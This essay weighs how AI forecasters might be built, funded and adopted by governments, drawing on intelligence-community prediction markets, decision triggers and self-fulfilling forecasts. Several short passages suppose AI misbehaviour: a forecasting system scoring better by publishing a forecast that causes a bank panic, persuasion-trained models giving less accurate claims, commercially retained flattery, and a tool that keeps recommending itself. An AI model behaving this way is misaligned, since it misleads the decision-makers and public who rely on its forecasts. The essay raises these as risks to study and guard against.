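IARPA also paid for the forecasting tournament that Tetlock's team won. The agencies circulated the team's training material, but none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include the tournament's forecasts in a finished report.

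### Cosmic Bazaar and its American counterpart

The British government opened a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reports that in the first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. They used only public information to answer questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date. The site had about 200 regular forecasters each month and ranked them by accuracy.

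Ciocca and colleagues recommend Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the United States because so many officials took part. High participation is weak evidence of success, since the American market also had thousands of forecasters and hardly anyone used their forecasts. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* notes that the results are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts were accurate or changed any decision.

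INFER, an American programme, opened to the public in February 2022 and later moved to the research organisation RAND. In May 2025, RAND hoped to make it the world's leading crowd-forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025), but it has since closed. RAND's online archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions.

Interviewees for Ciocca and colleagues' 2022 report gave an average probability of 74% that the US government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. It is too early to score that forecast, and "adopt" is ambiguous. The intelligence agencies ran their first prediction market for ten years without adopting it in any meaningful sense.

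### Why officials ignored the forecasts

The most detailed evidence comes from Samotin and colleagues' 25 interviews with national security professionals who knew about the market or the tournament. Sixty per cent described bureaucratic obstacles, such as having no office responsible for using the forecasts. Decision-makers' lack of interest came up in 56% of the interviews, and doubts or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy in 48%.

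Interest was low partly because the questions often didn't address the decisions officials faced. FAS's *Collaborative Intelligence* explains that IARPA chose questions that were easy to write and resolve, even though this made them less relevant to policy. That made sense for an experiment on accuracy, but it gave officials accurate answers to questions they hadn't asked. Letting officials submit their own questions would help, provided an editor then rewrote them so that forecasters could answer them.

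When the researchers asked what information should accompany a forecast, most interviewees wanted an explanation of the method. Only 8% brought up a lack of transparency when asked how to turn experimental forecasting projects into permanent ones, but that figure may understate how much unclear reasons matter. One interviewee said that officials struggled to interpret probabilities without the reasoning behind them, and the researchers counted this complaint under lack of interest.

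Analysts also did not have to respond to the forecasts. Sixty per cent of the interviewees would have required them to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement, but opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Many of the people Ciocca and colleagues spoke to preferred a narrower rule that would require an explanation only from analysts who disagree with the crowd. The narrower rule seems better because it adds writing only where there is something to explain, but both proposals rest on opinion and neither study tested them.

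Some analysts may have had reasons to exclude the forecasts. A record of everyone's probabilities shows who was wrong, and according to Arc Digital, Tetlock suspects that the American tournaments ended because they exposed how inaccurate experienced professionals were. AI forecasts would not remove this motive, since they can embarrass an analyst just as easily.

*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends fitting forecasts into methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Another approach is to have forecasters report directly to the people in charge. In a survey of 1,040 organisations (WAM, 2026), 41% of the foresight teams that reported to the chief executive or board were considered central to strategy, compared with 22% of other teams. This doesn't prove that changing who a team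 reports to makes it influential, because organisations that already value foresight are more likely to have the team report to the top.

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving decisions. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replies that the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American officials, but that most of the details are confidential. The comment's one public example is the institute's 2022 tournament, whose forecasts suggested that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks and helped persuade the foundation Coefficient Giving to call for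 better benchmarks.

That effect is real but modest. A reader objected that if the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction risk is much too low, an institute that relied on their judgement could have made the companies' policies worse. The chief executive answered that the work with companies has mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts broadly agree. Both groups could still be wrong, and evidence that officials listened to a forecast doesn't establish that it helped them.

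### What AI forecasters might change

The forecaster Robert de Neufville argues in Telling the Future that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than producing accurate ones. The probability of one outcome is of little use to a decision-maker who doesn't also know why it is likely, what would make it less likely, and how the alternatives compare. A human team is usually too slow and expensive to answer all of these questions, but an AI system can keep answering for as long as the decision-maker keeps asking.

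Scott Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that people may come to trust AI forecasts more readily than human ones. People who find it absurd when a human gives an election candidate an 11% chance may accept the same number from a computer, because science fiction has taught them to expect such precision from computers. An AI forecaster can also build a reputation as a product that everyone can consult, whereas a famous human forecaster has limited time. And if AI systems make some very good predictions over the next decade, the public may slowly come to rely on them, much as a few bad calls by experts in the late 2010s and early 2020s damaged trust in expertise.

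His pessimism comes from how people behave now. Governments already follow policies that no honest expert supports, so one more opposing expert may change nothing. Every day he sees intelligent people post claims that the AI on their phone would have corrected in a moment. He had also rejected an unwelcome AI forecast about his own favoured treaty. His pessimism is better supported in the short run, because the American agencies ignored forecasts they could already get for free.

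### Agreeing in advance what a forecast will trigger

Officials rarely have time to work out what a new probability means for them. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. It helps if the office has decided, before anything is urgent, what it will do at each probability.

The office starts from the decision and names the person who makes it. It lists the possible actions, then estimates what each would cost and how much of the damage it would prevent. An action is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is above this trigger:

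Trigger = cost of the action / (share of the loss it prevents × total loss)

Suppose a health ministry is worried about a new virus abroad, and a large outbreak at home would cost $10 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that the savings from the three measures add up.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test arriving travellers | $2 million | 5% | 0.4% |
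| Prepare hospitals | $50 million | 20% | 2.5% |
| Close schools | $1.5 billion | 50% | 30% |

If the forecast is 4%, the ministry tests travellers and prepares hospitals but leaves schools open. Preparing hospitals costs $50 million and saves $80 million on average (4% × 20% × $10 billion).

In interviews by Samotin and colleagues, one official argued that most important decisions don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Here the decision to close schools would depend on that difference, but a rise from 4% to 20% wouldn't change it. The ministry therefore learns where a more accurate forecast is worth paying for.

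The ministry also has to write down who supplies the forecast, how to combine forecasts that disagree, and when to stop each measure. For instance, if hospital preparations stopped only when the forecast fell below 1.5%, they wouldn't keep starting and stopping as the forecast moved around 2.5%. If the minister decides not to follow a trigger, they should have to publish a reason within a couple of days. This creates the duty to respond that the American programmes lacked, and still lets the minister overrule a bad forecast.

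Triggers give people a reason to manipulate the forecast. Someone who doesn't want to spend $50 million could argue for 2.4% instead of 2.6%, and no scoring rule would detect such a small change. The people who control the budget therefore shouldn't produce the forecast. The triggers also depend on a guess about the total loss, and would halve if that loss were $20 billion.

An existential risk might warrant action at a probability of 0.01%, which no forecaster can reliably tell from 0.1%. Decision-makers would often find it more practical to act on an observable event, such as the first infected health worker, having agreed beforehand that it would raise the risk enough to justify acting.

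### When people work with an AI forecaster

Many offices will want a person to check the AI's forecast before anyone acts on it. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported an encouraging early experiment in which people helped by a language model forecast more accurately than people who had a weaker assistant, even when the researchers had told the model to be overconfident. That comparison doesn't show whether the people improved on the AI's own forecasts, and the models are now well out of date.

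A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

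A reviewer can catch many of an AI system's mistakes and still make the final answers less accurate. Suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and the reviewer alone would get 75. The reviewer overrules the AI 15 times, correcting 5 of its 10 mistakes and spoiling 10 right answers. Together they get 85 right, which looks like a success compared only with the reviewer's 75 but is worse than the AI's 90.

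The experiments in the meta-analysis used older systems, but the pattern matters more as AI forecasters improve. Telling the Future already asks how much human supervision they still need. A human reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping, because they might catch the occasional disastrous error, such as a forecast that answers the wrong question.

An office can find out whether its reviewers help by recording each person's estimate before and after they see the AI's forecast, then scoring both estimates and the forecast for accuracy. Stastny and Lehner did something similar with intelligence reports. Reading the reports did not make people more accurate on average, and when readers moved their estimates away from a report's, they usually moved them in the right direction. The study had only five readers, so it is weak evidence about intelligence reports, but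 it shows that an office can use such records to detect when advice isn't helping.

Recording an estimate before consulting the AI also makes it harder for people to believe they would have reached the same view without it. Most participants in the experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice believed this about themselves.

### Persuasive explanations

Officials want reasons with their forecasts, but a good explanation can make a wrong forecast more convincing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

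According to Astral Codex Ten, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donations are some evidence against that prediction, though people who give to a cause they care about may not be acting against their own interests.

In a 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the training and prompting methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This suggests that a developer who rewards a forecasting model for convincing its readers could end up with worse information, and that officials shouldn't choose a system because they find its explanations convincing.

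It is safer to choose the system by its forecasting record and use its explanation to look for mistakes. One policy expert told Ciocca and colleagues that they would want to see the evidence against a forecast as well as for it. An office could have a second AI system write the case against the forecast, and show both cases at equal length. The official can then compare them, but two persuasive cases can still leave out the same fact.

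### When everyone consults similar models

If every government relies on similar AI systems, one error can mislead all of them at once. Suppose five governments each consult a system that misses a certain kind of danger 10% of the time, and any government that notices the danger will warn the others. All five would miss the danger in 1 case in 100,000 if the systems' errors were independent, but in 1 case in 10 if the systems always made the same errors.

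| Systems the governments use | Average number that miss the danger | Chance that all five miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Five with unrelated errors | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five with half their misses from a shared flaw | 0.5 | 1 in 20 |
| The same one | 0.5 | 1 in 10 |

A government doesn't lose accuracy by choosing the popular system, so it has little reason to avoid it. Yet if they all choose it, the chance that nobody notices the danger rises ten-thousandfold. Five less accurate systems could even be safer than one good one. If each missed the danger 20% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all five would miss it about one time in 3,000.

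Five independent systems would raise more false alarms than one shared system. If each system raises a false alarm 10% of the time, there is a 41% chance that at least one government will get one, compared with 10% if they share a system. The governments would need an easy way to check a warning from only one system before acting on it.

Forecasts from different companies' models aren't necessarily independent. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the market price it had seen on 26 of 122 questions. Two systems that did this would agree whether or not the market was right. However, Schoenegger and colleagues did not consistently find that a crowd's combined forecast was less accurate when its members used the same AI assistant.

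Astral Codex Ten proposes letting AI forecasters bet against each other on prediction markets. A model that was right when the others were wrong would make money, and anyone who didn't trust a particular company's model could use the market price instead. This should work well for elections and wars within the next year. It offers much less protection against an error that every model shares, since none would bet against it, or against a wrong forecast about 2100, since the winner would wait decades for the money.

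### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose a virus has a 20% chance of reaching a country if its airports stay open and a 2% chance if they close, and the government will close them whenever the forecast is above 5%. If the forecaster publishes a number above 5%, the airports close and the true chance is 2%. If the forecaster publishes 5% or less, they stay open and the true chance is 20%, so no single number can be right.

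The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both the risk if the government does nothing and the risk if it responds. The government should compare the first number with its trigger for action. Otherwise, an AI system that correctly predicted a response could forecast a low risk, and that forecast could lead officials not to respond.

Other forecasts help cause the events they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers stay calm and a 99% chance if they panic. If publishing a 5% forecast would keep them calm and publishing a 99% forecast would make them panic, either forecast would be accurate. But the expected Brier score, p(1 − p), is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast, and lower is better, so a system rewarded only for accuracy would score better by causing the panic.

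Training on questions about past events does not create this incentive, because the forecasts can't affect what has already happened. Developers should be more careful about rewarding a system for live forecasts that many people read.

Forecasts about existential risks could also help bring about what they predict. If donors believe an AI forecast that a treaty has a 1% chance of being adopted, they may stop funding the campaign for it and make adoption even less likely. A forecast that a rival country will soon build a dangerous AI system could persuade a government to hurry to build its own, which would give the rival a reason to hurry too. Both governments would learn more from forecasts of the danger if both race, if only one holds back, and if both hold back.

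Researchers could measure these effects on minor questions by publishing a random half of an AI system's forecasts and keeping the rest secret until the outcomes are known. If events with published forecasts turned out differently on average from those with secret ones, publishing the forecasts probably had an effect. It would be wrong to withhold a warning about an eruption for such an experiment, so researchers could test only minor questions, and the results may not apply to the forecasts that matter most.

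## Deciding whether to build these tools sooner

Developers will probably build most of these tools eventually, whether or not anyone worries about existential risk. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that some are worth building sooner because the tools reduce that risk, people can speed up their development, and having them even slightly earlier could matter a lot while AI is advancing quickly.

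Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt conclude that about 30% of the people who work on existential risk should focus on such applications now, and that more than half could sensibly do so once the applications become important. They present the 30% figure as a judgement, not a calculation, and it covers coordination tools and automated safety research as well as forecasting and fact-checking. They argue that few people do this work, that it could direct a great deal of AI labour, and that many people can do it in parallel, whereas political campaigners compete for a few positions of influence.

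### Why a few weeks could matter

When AI is improving fast, a tool that uses the latest models may be much better than one that lags months behind. The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. A system that screens for dangerous viruses, for example, is most valuable if it is running before AI makes such viruses easy to design.

Suppose a protective tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before a danger to a year after it. Bringing the tool forward by two months raises the chance that it arrives first from 50% to 58%, and bringing it forward by two weeks adds about 2 percentage points. If the tool were certain to be three years late, neither speedup would help.

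This argument applies better to virus screening than to forecasting. A forecasting tool has no single deadline, and it protects nobody until someone uses it. If an office takes two years to adopt new software, finishing the software two months early helps only if the office also starts adopting it two months early.

The claim that forecasting tools reduce risk is also less certain than their accuracy suggests. AI systems now forecast events a few months ahead about as well as good human forecasters, but nobody has shown that this has made a catastrophe less likely.

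### What markets will supply

It is hard to argue that donors need to speed up the development of forecasting tools, because accurate forecasts are already profitable, as the trading by one of Preseen's developers shows. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. With prices that far below its rivals', FutureSearch doesn't need a charity's help.

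Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that extra effort may speed up the most profitable or fashionable applications by only weeks or months. They expect a speedup of many months or even years for tools that make little money, are hard to imagine in advance, or face some other obstacle.

Markets also supply forecasts mainly on questions that people will pay to answer. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* puts trading on prediction markets at around $500 billion a year, and says that what we get for it is odds on every basketball player's performance and on whether bitcoin will rise in the next five minutes. The post argues against charitable funding on the grounds that all this private money has produced little of use, but the same evidence could equally show that private money goes to the wrong questions. In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*,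 the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive points out that prediction markets give traders little reason to work on distant or unlikely events, and have no good way to forecast a policy's effects. Markets also discourage traders from explaining their forecasts, because anyone who reads a good explanation can make the same bet.

Companies may also keep their best systems private. Hindustan Times reports that the British start-up Mantic feeds its AI paywalled data, and that other start-ups sell to hedge funds and governments. Vaintrob suggested scoring pundits' track records for the public to see. Preseen is trying something similar, but wants the scores for its own forecasts.

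Customers may even prefer less honest fact-checking and advice. In its *Request for Proposals* for projects on AI forecasting and sound reasoning, Coefficient Giving expects AI companies to stop their models inventing court cases, because customers notice, but doubts that the companies will remove subtler biases that don't hurt sales. Mild flattery often pleases users, so companies have a commercial reason to keep it.

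A donor's money could still make no difference if it only replaces money an investor would have provided. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that investors may take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough for the donation to help at a critical time. Donors can also choose tools that investors neglect, or use an early success to attract investors. This argument is convincing for public fact-checking and forecasts of rare disasters, but much weaker for general forecasting bots, which several well-funded companies are already competing to build.

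### Tools that help the wrong people

An accurate forecaster helps anyone who consults it. A government planning an invasion could ask how its neighbours would respond, and an AI company could ask how many safety tests it would have to skip to stay ahead of a rival. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some coordination tools could help a small group seize power and keep it. They also warn that tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion by making threats more credible.

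Finnveden's argument about unforced errors partly answers this worry, but only for people who don't want a catastrophe. Someone who would accept a 5% risk of disaster for a good chance of ruling a country might go ahead even with a perfect forecast, and better forecasts of how opponents will react could help them succeed. Publishing the tools would stop one group from monopolizing them, but it would also give them to groups that could not have built their own. It therefore seems safer to speed up work on forecasting shared dangers, such as pandemics, than work on forecasting opponents' reactions.

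The tools could also speed up AI progress in general, leaving less time to make AI safe. According to Forethought, this risk depends on the tool. Automated negotiation has little to do with the main work of improving AI, so it could affect the pace only by attracting investment, which would speed progress up, or by drawing talented people away from other AI work, which would slow it down. Both effects are probably small. Tools that automate research could have a larger effect, and Forethought would weigh any harm from faster AI progress against the benefit of having the tool earlier.

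Forecasting lies somewhere in between. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that paying for better forecasting could produce useful training data or encourage developers to chase benchmark scores. It still expects the net effect to be good, because its funding is modest, the projects apply existing models, and it tried to exclude work that would make models more deceptive or better at acting on their own. That seems reasonable for grants that are tiny compared with what AI companies spend on their models. The argument would be less reassuring if 30% of the field took up such work. Nobody has measured how much forecasting skill carries over to other tasks.

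Forethought thinks speeding up good tools is usually easier than slowing down dangerous ones, because one team can build a tool without permission, whereas stopping a tool requires nearly everyone to agree. Speeding up good tools also antagonizes fewer people. However, a team that wrongly believes its tool is safe can also release it without anyone else's agreement.

### When AI does the building

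Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) considers how the argument changes when AI does most of the research and programming. Forethought thinks the main obstacle to good epistemic tools two years earlier was model quality. Many useful tools could now run on existing models, but nobody has done the work to build them. Once AI systems can do that work, anyone willing to pay for enough computing power could quickly have a strong tool.

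Some evidence already suggests that these tools are becoming easier to build than to get adopted. One developer won the Metaculus Cup with a cheap bot, and American intelligence agencies hardly used the crowd forecasts they already had.

It would then be much harder to win adoption and trust than to build the software. Forethought's biggest worry about adoption is "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on a tool that doesn't deserve it and the tool keeps recommending itself over better rivals. Deliberate manipulation could cause this, but so could a mediocre product that happened to come first.

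It is also hard to check whether a tool leads people towards the truth. Short-range forecasts can be checked against outcomes, so automated research should be able to improve them safely. In philosophy, a system trained to produce whatever people find helpful could become very persuasive and still be wrong. Faster progress on such a tool could make matters worse, because people might rely on its answers about digital minds before anyone could detect its errors.

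### Data, scaffolds, computing power and adoption

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to bring a tool into use sooner: collecting training data and writing tests, building scaffolds around existing models, persuading those with computing power to devote it to the tool, and removing obstacles to adoption. Automated research would affect the value of each differently.

Data and tests look like the safest investment. Some data can only accumulate at human speed. For example, a research group that wants to automate its work later could start recording its discussions now, because a later AI system could not recreate conversations that nobody recorded. Models trained only on old text also look worth building, since researchers could use them to test many forecasting methods. Tests remain useful when AI models change, at least until the models get nearly everything right.

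Scaffolds lose their value much sooner. Forethought points out that deep learning made earlier generations of translation software obsolete, and a new model can do the same to a scaffold. Metaculus thinks a good forecasting scaffold gives about a nine-month lead, so building one makes sense if those months are critical, or if the scaffold produces data that will outlast it.

As research becomes automated, computing power will increasingly determine how much research gets done. Small charities will not be able to match the large AI companies' computing power, so their best option may be to convince companies, governments and rich donors to provide some for epistemic tools. The richest developers may also have commercial or political reasons to shape the tools in their favour. Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives could publicly test those developers' tools,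 which would cost less than building rivals.

Automated research helps less with adoption than with the other ways of getting these tools sooner. People need time to get used to a tool and build up a record of its successes, so it may be worth releasing one before it is very good. Releasing early is in tension with the worry about lock-in. Forethought replies that some tool will come first anyway, and that if careful developers hold back, less careful ones will get the advantage. It recommends making the tools open enough for outsiders to inspect how they work.

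The case for building early is strongest for fact-checking. Building a good fact-checker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, and responsible developers tend to have more of both than propagandists do. If computing power can replace them, propagandists will be able to build equally impressive fact-checkers. For forecasting, the same reasoning favours helping offices use existing systems over building another.

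### An illustrative estimate

Some invented chances for the four steps from warning to prevention show which improvements would help most. Suppose the chances are 50% for seeing the danger in time, 30% for belief, 40% for action and 30% for success:

Chance of prevention = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8%

Adding ten percentage points to the chance of either belief or success raises the chance of prevention to 2.4%, compared with 2.25% for acting and 2.16% for seeing. An extra point helps most at the steps where the chance is lowest. Adding ten points to all four steps raises the chance of prevention to 4.8%, a bigger gain than the four separate gains added together, because each improvement makes the others more valuable. Even if epistemic tools made seeing and believing certain, the chance of prevention would be only 12%.

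The calculation changes if the four figures are averages over different dangers. Suppose half of all dangers are familiar, like a new strain of flu, and have chances of 80%, 50%, 60% and 50% at the four steps. The other half are strange and have chances of 20%, 10%, 20% and 10%. The averages are still 50%, 30%, 40% and 30%, but a danger that does well at one step now tends to do well at the others:

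| Improvement | Same chances for every danger | Half familiar, half strange |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Somebody always sees the danger | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| Those in power always believe the warning | 6.0% | 12.2% |
| They always act on it | 4.5% | 10.1% |
| The action always succeeds | 6.0% | 12.2% |

With this correlation, the chance of prevention is more than three times as high, but nearly all of that chance comes from the familiar dangers. People would prevent 12% of those and only 0.04% of the strange ones. Perfect foresight now raises the total chance by about a quarter instead of doubling it, because people already see most of the dangers they can do something about. For the strange dangers, perfect foresight alone would raise the chance of prevention only to 0.2%, so preventing them would take improvements at several steps at once.

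Correlation can also lower the chance of prevention, since some warnings may become convincing only when it is almost too late. If half of all dangers have a 50% chance of belief and a 10% chance of success, and the other half have a 10% chance of belief and a 50% chance of success, the averages don't change but the chance of prevention drops from 1.8% to 1%.

The first set of figures also gives a rough value for building a tool sooner. Suppose a fact-checking tool would raise the chance of prevention from 1.8% to 2.4%, but only if it arrived before the danger. In the earlier example, bringing the tool forward by two months made it about 8 percentage points more likely to arrive first. That would raise the chance of prevention by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If the danger would otherwise kill eight billion people, this is equivalent to saving four million lives on average.

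Other work on the same danger gets the same enormous multiplier, so the multiplier alone is not a reason to prefer building the tool sooner. If the same people could instead raise the chance that the action succeeds from 30% to 31%, perhaps by improving vaccines, they would add 0.06 points, slightly more than the faster tool would. Someone could accept all three of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's premises and still think that 5% of the field is enough. The right share depends on what those people would otherwise achieve and on how quickly the best opportunities run out as more people join.

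### Who funded and built the tools in 2025 and 2026

Much of the dedicated funding has gone to small, short projects. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered each participant $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks of work on pilot tools, from July to October 2025. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt disclose that the foundation also supported Cotton-Barratt's work on the case for building such tools.

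Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* announces grants to 24 more builders. The programme, run with the free-speech group FIRE, has backed more than 100 projects. Each new project gets $1,000 to $10,000 and has 90 days to produce a prototype. One will label social media posts whose claims differ from their sources, and another is a search engine for evidence and counter-claims. Grants of this size are enough to build a tool if Forethought is right that costs are falling, but they don't pay for the years it may take to get an institution to use it.

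Coefficient Giving's call for proposals was much larger, offering about $8–10 million in total and typically $100,000 to $1 million per project over six months to two years. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through other programmes, including one on transformative AI. EA Funds is starting a Transformative AI Fund, which lists forecasting among the fields it will support.

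None of these funders appears to have published how many prototypes people still use or how many decisions the prototypes changed. Coefficient Giving did ask applicants for benchmarks that measure whether forecasting tools are relevant to decisions, which existing accuracy tests don't cover. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive suggests comparing its work with that of think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure. The chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, but admits to "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether forecasting research will have enough impact.
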